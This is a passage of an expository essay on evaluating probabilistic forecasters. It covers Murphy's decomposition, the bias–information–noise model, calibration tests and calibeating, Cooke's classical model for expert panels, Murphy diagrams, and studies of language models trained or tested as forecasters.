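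Bröcker uses a wider comparison, due to DeGroot and Fienberg, that needs only the forecasts. One forecaster is at least as well informed as another if we could imitate the other's record by adding randomness to the first one's forecasts. We can imitate C's record this way using B's forecasts. We randomly choose five-sixths of the questions that B put at 70% and five-eighteenths of those B put at 30%, then change the forecasts for the chosen questions to 100% and the rest to 0%. On average this reproduces C's record of 50 questions at 100%, of which 30 resolve yes, and 50 at 0%, of which 10 do. B therefore has higher resolution than C under every strictly proper rule. When neither forecaster can imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the rule.

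### Estimating the split from a real record

A, B and C use at most two probabilities each, but real forecasters use dozens. If someone gives 100 questions 100 different probabilities, each group contains a single question, so its frequency is 0 or 1. The formula then gives perfect resolution and a miscalibration equal to the whole Brier score, regardless of how much the forecaster knows.

The usual solution is to put similar forecasts into bins. MacKay gives an example with five bins, in which every event that seems 0% to 20% likely gets a forecast of 10%, and so on. But if a forecaster can tell 1% events from 19% events, putting both in one bin makes the resolution too low. The three terms also no longer add up exactly to the Brier score unless the forecaster gave the same number for every event in a bin.

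Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance differences between small groups look like information. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing sorts 100 questions at random into ten groups of ten, and each question has a 40% chance of resolving yes. Some groups will contain more yes answers than others by chance, so the estimated resolution will average 0.24 × 9/100, or about 0.022, which is more than half of C's.

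Ferro and Fricker (2012) found that the standard estimates of miscalibration are too high on average and those of uncertainty are too low, while estimates of resolution can err in either direction. For independent questions, the resolution estimate is too high on average when there are many bins and the forecaster has modest information. It can be too low on average when the forecaster separates yes from no almost perfectly, but by at most the uncertainty divided by the number of questions, which would be 0.0024 here. Ferro and Fricker also showed that no unbiased version of the split is possible.

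Recalibrating after the fact has a related problem, since it uses the answers to correct the forecasts. This matters little for C, who has 50 questions for each label. If C's true frequencies are 60% and 20%, forecasts corrected using one set of 100 questions should score about 0.204 on the next set. After recalibration, the know-nothing forecaster with ten groups would average 0.216 on the original questions but 0.264 on new ones, which is worse than the 0.24 from saying 40% every time.

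A fairer test is to fit the correction on earlier questions and score it on later ones. But an AI system's habits may not last that long, because its developers may retrain or replace it before the later questions resolve.

### Separating bias from noise

Murphy's split measures a forecaster's miscalibration but doesn't identify its cause. Some people lean the same way on every question, while others are erratic, and these problems need different remedies. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these errors from each other and from a lack of information.

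They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 60% and 0%. A noisy forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realizing that one of them comes from an unrelated coin, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

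The noisy forecaster has the same evidence about the outcome as the one who saw the first toss, but gets a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.125. Always forecasting 25% would score 0.19. In Murphy's terms, the noisy forecaster has less resolution (0.02 against 0.06) because a reader who sees only the forecasts can't tell which toss was relevant. Satopää and colleagues count the two forecasters as equally informed and attribute the difference to noise. So "information" in their model means what the forecaster has learned, some of which may not be recoverable from the forecasts.

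In the full model, an event happens if Z*, a hidden total of everything relevant to it, is above zero. The forecaster works from Z, an imperfect reading of that total. Both are normally distributed, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean omniscience. In the model, forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. They report Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A single forecast can't show whether an error came from bias or noise, so Satopää and colleagues estimate the components for whole groups of forecasters over many questions.

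They applied the model to the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They coded the questions so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. On 140 questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08 and untrained individuals had 0.19.

| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in untrained group's expected score |
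| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

The effect of improving one component depends on the other two (more information helps little if the forecasts are very noisy), so the percentages are averages over all six orders of changing the components. By this accounting, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from being less noisy, and only about a sixth from knowing more. Across all the groups they compared, Satopää and colleagues estimated that eliminating noise would cut the less accurate group's score by roughly 50%, and that eliminating bias or supplying perfect information would each cut it by about 25%. An average forecaster might therefore gain less from an hour or so of reading about AI than from a more consistent way of turning evidence into probabilities.

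Training in probabilistic reasoning gave a similar result. Its designers meant it to reduce biases, such as neglect of base rates. Among people working alone, it lowered the expected score by 6.2% by reducing noise and by 0.8% by reducing bias, and none of the reduction came from information.

These percentages depend on a model that fits imperfectly. The published contributions imply that the model predicts a Brier score of about 0.25 for the untrained individuals, who scored 0.19, so the percentages are better read as a rough ranking. The model also treats overconfidence as noise, so C, who turns every 60% into 100%, would look noisy even if perfectly consistent. The superforecasters may therefore look steadier partly because they judge their confidence better.

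### The same split for AI forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this model to AI systems in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper rule. For each training question, a copy produced eight forecasts, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They then tested the copies on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have scored 0.204.

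The original model scored 0.186. The copy trained on the Brier score got 0.1648 and the copy trained on the log score 0.1653, which is almost a tie, but they got there differently. These are the estimated reductions in the original model's expected score, with the copy trained on a rule called Beta(8,8), which puts most weight on forecasts near 50%, for comparison:

| Training rule | Brier score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
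| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Log | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

The copy trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst score of the five, although it gained about as much from information as the copy trained on the Brier score. It had become noisier than the original model.

All five rules reward honesty, so a perfectly trained forecaster would give the same answers under any of them. With limited training, the rules differ in which mistakes they correct most strongly. Turtel and colleagues checked this by training three copies on the Brier score and three on the log score. The log-trained copies had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, so the original ranking on that score was probably luck. But the Brier-trained copies' forecasts again carried more information, while the log-trained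 copies' forecasts had less noise and less bias. The estimated probability of each of these differences was above 99.9%.

A user may prefer a steadier system when acting on a single answer, but a better-informed, noisier one when they can ask many times and combine the answers. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), a follow-up by Satopää and colleagues, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Combining repeated answers from one AI system seems to help in a similar way. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers to each question, the Brier score improved by 0.0038 for the original Brier-trained copy and by 0.0026 for the log-trained copy.

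For both rules, however, the largest gain came from reducing bias, which was not the case when people were trained in the tournament. The trained copies gave low probabilities more often than the original model, and only 27% of their training questions had resolved yes. Part of what they learned may have been that most questions of this kind resolve no. The experiment also used only one model and one set of questions, so it can't show that the Brier score generally produces better-informed AI forecasters.

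## Why good calibration does not show expertise, and Cooke's second measure

The repeater, who always states the base rate, is perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. The repeater has to know the base rate, but a forecaster can become well calibrated even without knowing it.

### Passing the test in ignorance

Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain each day and then sees whether it rained. In 1998, Foster and Vohra published a proof that a randomized way of choosing the forecasts makes the calibration error shrink toward zero, whatever the weather. They review the result in *Calibration* (2011). Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many journals rejected the 1998 paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

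Hart's own 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who picks each day's weather and may want the forecaster to look bad. The forecaster has to randomize because a rainmaker who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

Suppose instead that the rainmaker has to reveal their strategy first, including any dice they plan to roll. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest of ten values: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Rounding puts the forecast off by at most 5 percentage points, and over enough days luck adds no more than about another 5. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could choose. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, in a finite game where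 both sides may randomize, the forecaster then has a single randomized strategy that does well against all the rainmaker's strategies. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the rainmaker or the weather.

Hart showed that 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 points, and in general that N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but others have since found simple ones. Because of these strategies, even a very long record of good calibration doesn't prove knowledge. They wouldn't help someone with 20 long-range questions about AI, though, because the forecaster needs a long series of outcomes to adjust to.

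Other tests have the same weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can nearly always pass any test that gives its verdict after a finite time and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. A test can avoid this weakness by relying on the limits of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple one that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which experts believe is infeasible.

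Setting a pass mark on a proper score doesn't solve the problem either, because the tester would have to know in advance how predictable the events were.

### Two forecasters are easier to test than one

The impossibility results apply to a forecaster tested alone. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose "cross-calibration", which checks how often the event happens for each combination of the forecasters' predictions. If one expert keeps giving a 40% chance of rising unemployment in the same months that another gives 30%, unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one of them must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant rival fails except when the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a topological sense.

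*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares two experts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes that occurred. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores, so the test in effect compares log scores. If the true chance is always 40%, an expert who says 40% gains an average of 0.023 nats per question over one who says 30%. At that rate, the ratio takes about 130 questions to reach 20 to 1.

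They also explain why a second expert makes such a difference. If each day's weather were settled in advance by a fair coin flip, 50% would be the correct forecast for anyone who couldn't see the flips, and no fair test of that person alone could reject that forecast. An expert who had seen the flips would say 100% or 0% and always be right, and comparing the two records would show that the 50% forecasts were worse.

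*On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that the ratio test can pick the wrong expert, and that cross-calibration can fail to credit an expert for foreseeing something the other called impossible. The paper's own test avoids both problems by picking a winner only if the ratio grows without limit, but no finite record can establish that it does.

A more serious difficulty is that the guarantees assume one of the experts knows the truth. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when nobody does, several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters will almost never pass together, but some true experts also fail it. Probably nobody knows the true probabilities for long-range questions about AI, so a comparison can still show who did better, but not that the winner's probabilities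 are right.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that we should test experts by their Brier scores, not by calibration alone. They split the score into miscalibration and "refinement", which is the score the forecaster would have if each stated probability were corrected to the observed frequency, or uncertainty minus resolution in Murphy's terms. Anyone can drive miscalibration toward zero, but lowering refinement takes knowledge. If rain usually comes in two-day spells, a forecaster who notices this can pick out days that are 90% likely to be wet or 90% likely to be dry, and the refinement score for those days is 0.09. If each day's weather were an independent coin flip, no way of sorting the days could bring refinement much below 0.25 in the long run.

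A forecaster who followed Foster and Vohra's strategy would have to ignore any such knowledge. Foster and Hart found a simple way to gain calibration without losing expertise. When the original forecaster says 70%, for example, a second forecaster announces how often the event happened the earlier times the first one said 70%. In the long run, the second forecaster's Brier score is lower than the first's by the full amount of the first's miscalibration. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", and it works for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary.

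The cost is that early averages are unreliable. If the original forecaster uses k different probabilities on t questions, the second forecaster's score exceeds the refinement score by at most

(k/t)(ln(t/k) + 1)

Forecaster C from the earlier example said only 0% or 100% and had a miscalibration of 0.10. Over 100 questions, the bound is 0.098, so in the worst case calibeating C would gain almost nothing. Over 1,000 questions, the bound falls to 0.014. Anyone who hears C's forecasts can therefore eventually use C's information without the overconfidence.

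In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart asked whether these results depend on the Brier score. They found that a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated under every bounded proper rule, but a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may fail to do so under a different rule. This can happen even if both are perfectly calibrated, because the two rules may rank the forecasters' refinement differently. They solve this by grouping questions by the pair of answers the two forecasters gave and correcting the label of each pair.

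### Cooke's classical model

These methods need long runs of questions. An agency that asks 20 specialists how far melting ice will raise sea levels may wait decades for the answer, but it has to decide now whose judgment to trust. Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, published his "classical model" for such panels in 1991. It scores accuracy and sharpness separately, then multiplies the two scores.

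The experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst has or will soon have the answers. For each one, an expert gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile, which are the values that the expert thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three numbers mark out four ranges, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the observed shares s₁ to s₄. With n seed questions, the test statistic is

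2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Statistical accuracy is the p-value of this statistic, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is roughly the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would get a record at least this far off by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat distribution over a background range:

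Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in the expert's i-th range. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, or zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose two experts estimate how many days each of ten tests lasted before an AI system passed it. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert repeats one set of three numbers for all ten tests, and the background range is always 0 to 100 days.

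| | Wide expert | Narrow expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 50, 80 days | 45, 50, 55 days |
| Answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Test statistic | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.003 |

The narrow expert is nearly eight times as informative by this measure, but the wide expert is over 400 times as accurate and gets 98% of the weight even without a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the wide expert gets all the weight.

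### Results from 49 panels

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyzed 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts in 49 studies made on seed questions. Each panel answered 7 to 21 questions, most often 10. The true answers fell far too often at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions, so as a group the experts were overconfident.

To test whether some experts were really better than others, Nane and Cooke shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If all the experts were equally good, shuffling would not tend to change the spread of their accuracy scores. But in 38 of the 49 studies, the scores were more spread out in the real panel than in the typical shuffled one. Luck alone would very rarely produce that many.

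In a 2018 study of ice sheets, however, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the answers fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts less than 2%. The experts tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, and no choice of weights can remove an error that the whole panel shares.

Nane and Cooke then compared several ways of combining each panel into one forecast. The table gives medians over the 49 studies. The last column is the average distance between the forecast's median and the true answer, as a percentage of the answer.

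| Forecast | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Error of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Classical model, one set of weights | 0.55 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Classical model, weights vary by question | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |
| The one expert with the smallest error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

The expert whose medians came closest to the answers usually had intervals that were much too narrow. Making accurate best guesses and judging how uncertain they are seem to be largely separate skills.

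The classical model's results in this table somewhat overstate its performance, because the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews attempts at a fairer test. In the largest, Eggstaff and colleagues set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of 62 studies, and their score was typically about two and a half times as high. But that score was accuracy times informativeness, which the weights are designed to reward.

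Robert Clemen had earlier tested performance weights by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the others. They won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objects that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever did badly on it. For example, suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every flip while another gives it 20%. Weights based on how well each expert predicted the flips should then be equal. If we remove one tail, the remaining flips favor the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives heads a 68% chance when we test it on that tail.

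In a follow-up, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) examined how much the results depend on the chi-square test. They applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 estimates from the 49 studies and to simulated estimates with known biases. Performance weights gave more accurate combinations than equal weights on four of the five measures. The exception was a measure based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which failed to detect important biases.

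Nane and Cooke had already found a reason for this in their own version of the CRPS, which scores the percentile of the expert's forecast at which the true answer falls, instead of the answer itself. It can't distinguish an expert who always guesses too high, so that every true answer falls at the 40th percentile, from one for whom the true answers fall equally often at the 40th and 60th. Unlike the ordinary CRPS, this version isn't proper.

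### Sharpness is not information about the outcome

Informativeness in the classical model means sharpness, so an expert whose estimates are narrow but wrong scores well on it. In the example, each expert gave the same numbers for every test. Neither could tell a test that AI would pass early from one that would last, so neither had any information in the sense of resolution.

Sharpness is evidence of information only when accuracy doesn't fall. An expert who knew something about each test could give intervals 30 days wide, keep the same accuracy as the expert with wide intervals, and have an informativeness of about 0.8 instead of 0.23. The accuracy factor therefore has to penalize intervals that are too narrow, but it does this unreliably when there are few seed questions. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of answers. With five seed questions, this expert has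 a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on accuracy, and with ten the chance is still 14%.

Another weakness is that one panelist's wild guess can change everyone's informativeness, because Nane and Cooke use a background range 20% wider than the smallest one containing the true answer and every expert's quantiles. If such a guess stretched the range in the example to 200 days, the wide expert's informativeness would rise from 0.23 to 0.83 and the narrow expert's from 1.76 to 2.39. The difference between them would barely change, consistent with Nane and Cooke's remark that the measure is insensitive to the size of the range. But weights depend on the ratio of the narrow expert's informativeness to the wide expert's, which would fall from nearly eight to less than three.

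The product is also proper only asymptotically, meaning that honest reporting is sure to maximize the expected score only as the number of seed questions grows without limit. In Cooke's simulations with five seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert averages 0.50 on accuracy, and one whose "90%" intervals are really 80% intervals averages 0.41. Suppose an expert with bell-shaped beliefs has an honest 90% interval covering 40% of the background range. Labeling the narrower 80% interval as 90% raises informativeness from 0.55 to 0.76. Leaving the cutoff aside, the expected product rises from 0.28 to 0.31, so the expert scores better by overstating confidence. More seed questions reduce this incentive, because the accuracy test then detects overconfidence more reliably.

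### Honesty and quality

Cooke has long argued against judging experts by adding up a proper score over the seed questions. Rules for single questions were designed to reward honesty, and in Cooke's view they aren't generally suited to measuring the quality of experts. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the forecasts were obviously wrong in the second case. This is a fair criticism of the total score, but Murphy's split does reveal the difference, because the 0.25 is all uncertainty with 50 heads and all miscalibration with 100.

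Nane and Cooke's other example is less convincing. Two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, and each gives each of the ten probabilities 5%, 15%, ..., 95% on 100 days. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each probability below 50% and on 99% of the days at each probability above 50%. The second expert has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, and Nane and Cooke take this as a sign that high resolution can outweigh bad accuracy in the score.

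But the second expert knows far more about the weather. Cooke describes the two as equally informative because they use the same probabilities equally often, but this shows only that their forecasts are equally sharp. Even someone who took the forecasts at face value and carried an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain passed some threshold would do at least as well with the second expert, whatever the threshold.

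Cooke's concern for accuracy makes more sense for the panels the classical model was built for. Experts on real panels are mostly overconfident, unlike the second rain expert, and an agency that trusts their intervals may prepare for too narrow a range of outcomes. Ten seed questions are also too few to correct an expert's labels by calibeating.

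## When proper rules disagree about who knows more

Proper rules can disagree about which of two forecasters is better, even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and differ only in how much information their forecasts carry. The disagreement can persist however many questions they answer.

Suppose D and E answer a long series of questions about AI, half of which resolve yes. D says 0% on a quarter of the questions and two-thirds on the others. E says 20% on half of the questions and 80% on the other half. Events happen exactly as often as each of them states.

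| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0% on a quarter, 2/3 on the rest | 0.167 | 0.477 |
| E | 20% on half, 80% on half | 0.160 | 0.500 |

E has the better Brier score and D has the better log score. Resolution in Murphy's split also depends on the rule, so it doesn't settle which of them knows more. E has the higher resolution under the Brier score (0.090 against 0.083), but D has the higher resolution under the log score (0.216 nats against 0.193).

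### A proper rule is a mixture of decisions

The disagreement makes more sense if we think about people who have to act on the forecasts. Suppose a company runs an old program and wants to know whether criminals will start using AI to attack it within a year. Replacing the program would cost a fifth as much as an attack, so the company should replace it if the chance of attacks is above 20%. If an attack costs 1, replacing the program needlessly wastes 0.2. Keeping it when attacks come costs 1 but saves the 0.2, so that mistake costs a net 0.8.

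Other users have other thresholds. Someone with threshold t acts if the forecast p is above t, and loses

t if p > t and the answer is no

1 − t if p ≤ t and the answer is yes

and nothing otherwise. For any fixed t, this loss is itself a proper rule, though not a strictly proper one. At t = 50% it is the rule that counts wrong calls, apart from scale.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds. If L_t is the loss of the user with threshold t, then

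S(p, y) = ∫ w(t) L_t(p, y) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1 and w(t) is the weight the rule puts on that user. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The weight also has a meaning on the graph of expected loss: w(t) is how sharply the rule's dome bends at t, or −H″(t).

For the Brier score, w(t) = 2 at every threshold. If the answer is no, a forecast of p misleads only users with thresholds below p, and the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p², which is the Brier score for that forecast. For the log score, w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%. It therefore puts much more weight on people who would act on a small chance, or who would hold back unless nearly certain.

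This matters for forecasts of rare but serious events. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 5% adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier score, about the same as saying 50% when the true chance is 55%. The log score penalizes the first error about 30 times as much as the second.

The expected losses of people who follow D and E show where each forecaster is better:

| User's threshold | Loss from following D | Loss from following E |
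| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A user with a 10% threshold acts on every forecast E makes, because even E's low forecasts are above 10%, whereas D tells that user when there is no danger. D is useless to a user with a 70% threshold, because its forecasts never exceed two-thirds, while E identifies a group of questions worth acting on. D is better for users with thresholds below 40%, E is better between 40% and 80%, and neither prompts users with higher thresholds to act.

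Under the Brier score, D gains 0.020 on E from the thresholds below 40% and loses 0.027 from those above, so E scores better overall. With the log score's weights, D gains 0.082 and loses 0.059, so D scores better. Whether D or E knows more therefore depends on whose decisions matter.

### When one forecaster is better for everyone

Sometimes all users agree that one forecaster is at least as useful as another. As shown earlier, adding randomness to B's forecasts reproduces C's record. So once both forecasters' labels are corrected, nobody can make better decisions with C's forecasts than with B's.

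The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that the converse also holds. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, we can always imitate the second from the first in this way. DeGroot and Fienberg, who applied the idea to forecasters in 1983, would call the corrected B more "refined" than the corrected C. (This is an ordering of forecasters, unlike Foster and Hart's refinement score, which is a number that depends on the rule.)

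Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked, including D and E. Adding randomness to E's forecasts can't produce D's group of questions that never resolve yes, because some questions in each of E's groups do. Adding randomness to D's forecasts can't produce E's group that resolves yes 80% of the time, because D's groups resolve yes at most two-thirds of the time.

The earlier result on information implies that an expert who knows everything a rival knows, and uses it correctly, is better for every user. But real experts usually know different things and make mistakes with what they know. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes it as rare for one forecast to beat another under every suitable score.

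Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose checking for this with a graph they call a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. The horizontal axis shows the threshold, and the vertical axis shows the average loss of users with that threshold. Each forecaster has one curve. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster scores at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, some proper rules favor one forecaster and others favor the other. A forecaster's Brier score is twice the area under its curve.

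For yes-or-no questions, the curves are straight between one stated probability and the next, so you only need to compare them just below and just above each probability that either forecaster used. The graph also works for a single best guess of a quantity, such as next year's top benchmark score. The user with threshold t then decides whether to pay t for something whose value will equal the outcome.

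With a finite record, the curves may cross, or fail to cross, by chance. Ehm and colleagues draw 95% confidence bands around the difference between the curves, but these apply to one threshold at a time, so a gap somewhere along the graph may still be due to chance. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) offers a simple test of the stronger claim that one forecaster is better at every threshold.

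### How much the choice matters in practice

Researchers long believed that the choice of proper rule made little difference, because the usual rules tended to rank people in much the same order. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers tested this using forecasts of world events that members of the public had made on a website. They took ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions and ranked them under different rules.

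The rankings under the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. The person ranked third by Brier score came last by log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The ranking under a third rule, which put most of its weight on thresholds around 80%, had a correlation of 0.81 with the Brier ranking, but the top forecaster under that rule was only sixth by Brier score.

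Ten people and 21 questions are a small sample, so some of this reshuffling must be noise. Merkle and Steyvers also took 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions and compared each person with the average of everyone's forecasts on the questions that person had chosen. By Brier score, the average beat 519 of the 624, the usual "wisdom of crowds" effect. Under a rule with most of its weight on low thresholds, it beat only 333, or about half.

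On these questions, "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a leader losing power. The crowd's average was good at predicting no change, but it sometimes gave low probabilities to changes that then happened. The second rule penalizes that mistake in particular. The rule is somewhat extreme because it gives nearly the same score to any forecast between about 70% and 100%, and Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend it for general use.

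Both the Brier-like rule and the low-threshold rule belong to the "beta family", whose weights are

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1)

The Beta(8,8) rule that Turtel and colleagues used to train a language model is another member. Merkle and Steyvers suggest first choosing the ratio α/(α + β), which reflects how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. With the ratio fixed, the remaining choice usually affected the rankings much less. But fixing the ratio wouldn't have settled their own first example, because the Brier and log scores both treat false alarms and misses symmetrically.

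They also point out that a proper rule constrains the forecaster much more than the person who picks the rule. Someone comparing AI systems could look at the results and then choose a strictly proper rule under which a favored system wins. Announcing the rule in advance prevents this, and publishing the whole Murphy diagram makes such a choice easier to spot.

### The informativeness gap

A Murphy diagram shows who benefits from each forecaster, but it doesn't reduce the comparison to a single number. Feng and Tang (2025) propose such a number, the informativeness gap, in *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors*. The gap of D over E is the most that any user could gain, on average, by following D instead of E. Raising the stakes would increase any gain, so they consider only decisions in which the payoff from each action differs by at most 1 between a yes and a no.

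For calibrated forecasters there is a simple formula. Let F(p) be the share of a forecaster's probabilities that are at or below p, and let K(t) be the area under F from 0 to t. Then

gap of D over E = 2 × the largest value of K_D(t) − K_E(t)

At t = 20%, K_D is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and K_E is 0, so D's gap over E is 0.10. At t = 2/3, K_E is 0.233 and K_D is 0.167, so E's gap over D is 0.133. If D's gap over E were zero, E would be at least as good for everyone, as in Blackwell's order, and the same holds with D and E swapped.

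In the formula, K_D(t) − K_E(t) equals the loss from following E minus the loss from following D at threshold t, so the informativeness gap is twice the largest vertical distance between the curves in the Murphy diagram. The factor of two appears because Feng and Tang let users bet on either side, which doubles the loss from a wrong decision compared with the example of the company with the old program.

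To cover miscalibrated forecasters, they add a correction to K(t). In the notation of Murphy's split, it becomes

K(t) + Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)

where the sum covers only the groups with a stated probability p_k at or below t. The gap is still twice the largest distance between the curves in the Murphy diagram.

Feng and Tang illustrate this with rain forecasts in a place where it rains on half the days. One forecaster always says 50%. A second says 100% before most rainy days and 0% before most dry ones. On the remaining days the second forecaster says 49% or 51%, and rain is slightly more common when the forecast is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but nobody would do better by following the first.

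A third forecaster says 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day. Feng and Tang mistakenly write that some users would do better with the constant 50% forecast, but their own formula gives a gap of zero. Users with thresholds between 1% and 99% always make the right decision with the third forecaster, and the rest make the same decisions with either forecast. Some users would do better with the constant forecast if the other forecaster were overconfident. If a forecaster says 0% or 100% and is right 99% of the time, the constant forecast has a gap of 0.01 over that forecaster. The gap comes from users with very low thresholds, who should take precautions every day but don't when they hear 0%.

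### Language models forecasting rain and Bitcoin

Feng and Tang tried the measure on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, four language models that much stronger systems have since overtaken. The models forecast ten kinds of event. Two concerned rain, which the models predicted from five weather readings, and eight concerned whether Bitcoin's closing price would rise by more than a certain amount in a day.

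In two of the comparisons, the usual measures gave no clear winner. Calibration error here is the average distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Question and model | Brier score | Calibration error | Informativeness gap over the other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain in a day: Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| Rain in a day: Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Bitcoin up $100: Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 |
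| Bitcoin up $100: GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 |

On rain, Gemini had the better Brier score and Qwen had slightly better calibration. On Bitcoin, the two models were almost tied on both measures. Feng and Tang favor Gemini in both cases because its largest advantage over Qwen is greater than Qwen's largest advantage over it.

That is a reasonable tiebreaker, but using it means choosing whose decisions matter. It judges each model at the threshold where the model looks best against its rival. On rain, those thresholds were 65% for Gemini and 23% for Qwen. Someone who would act once the chance of rain reaches 23% should still prefer Qwen. The gap also doesn't show that either model is worth following, since both Bitcoin scores are worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

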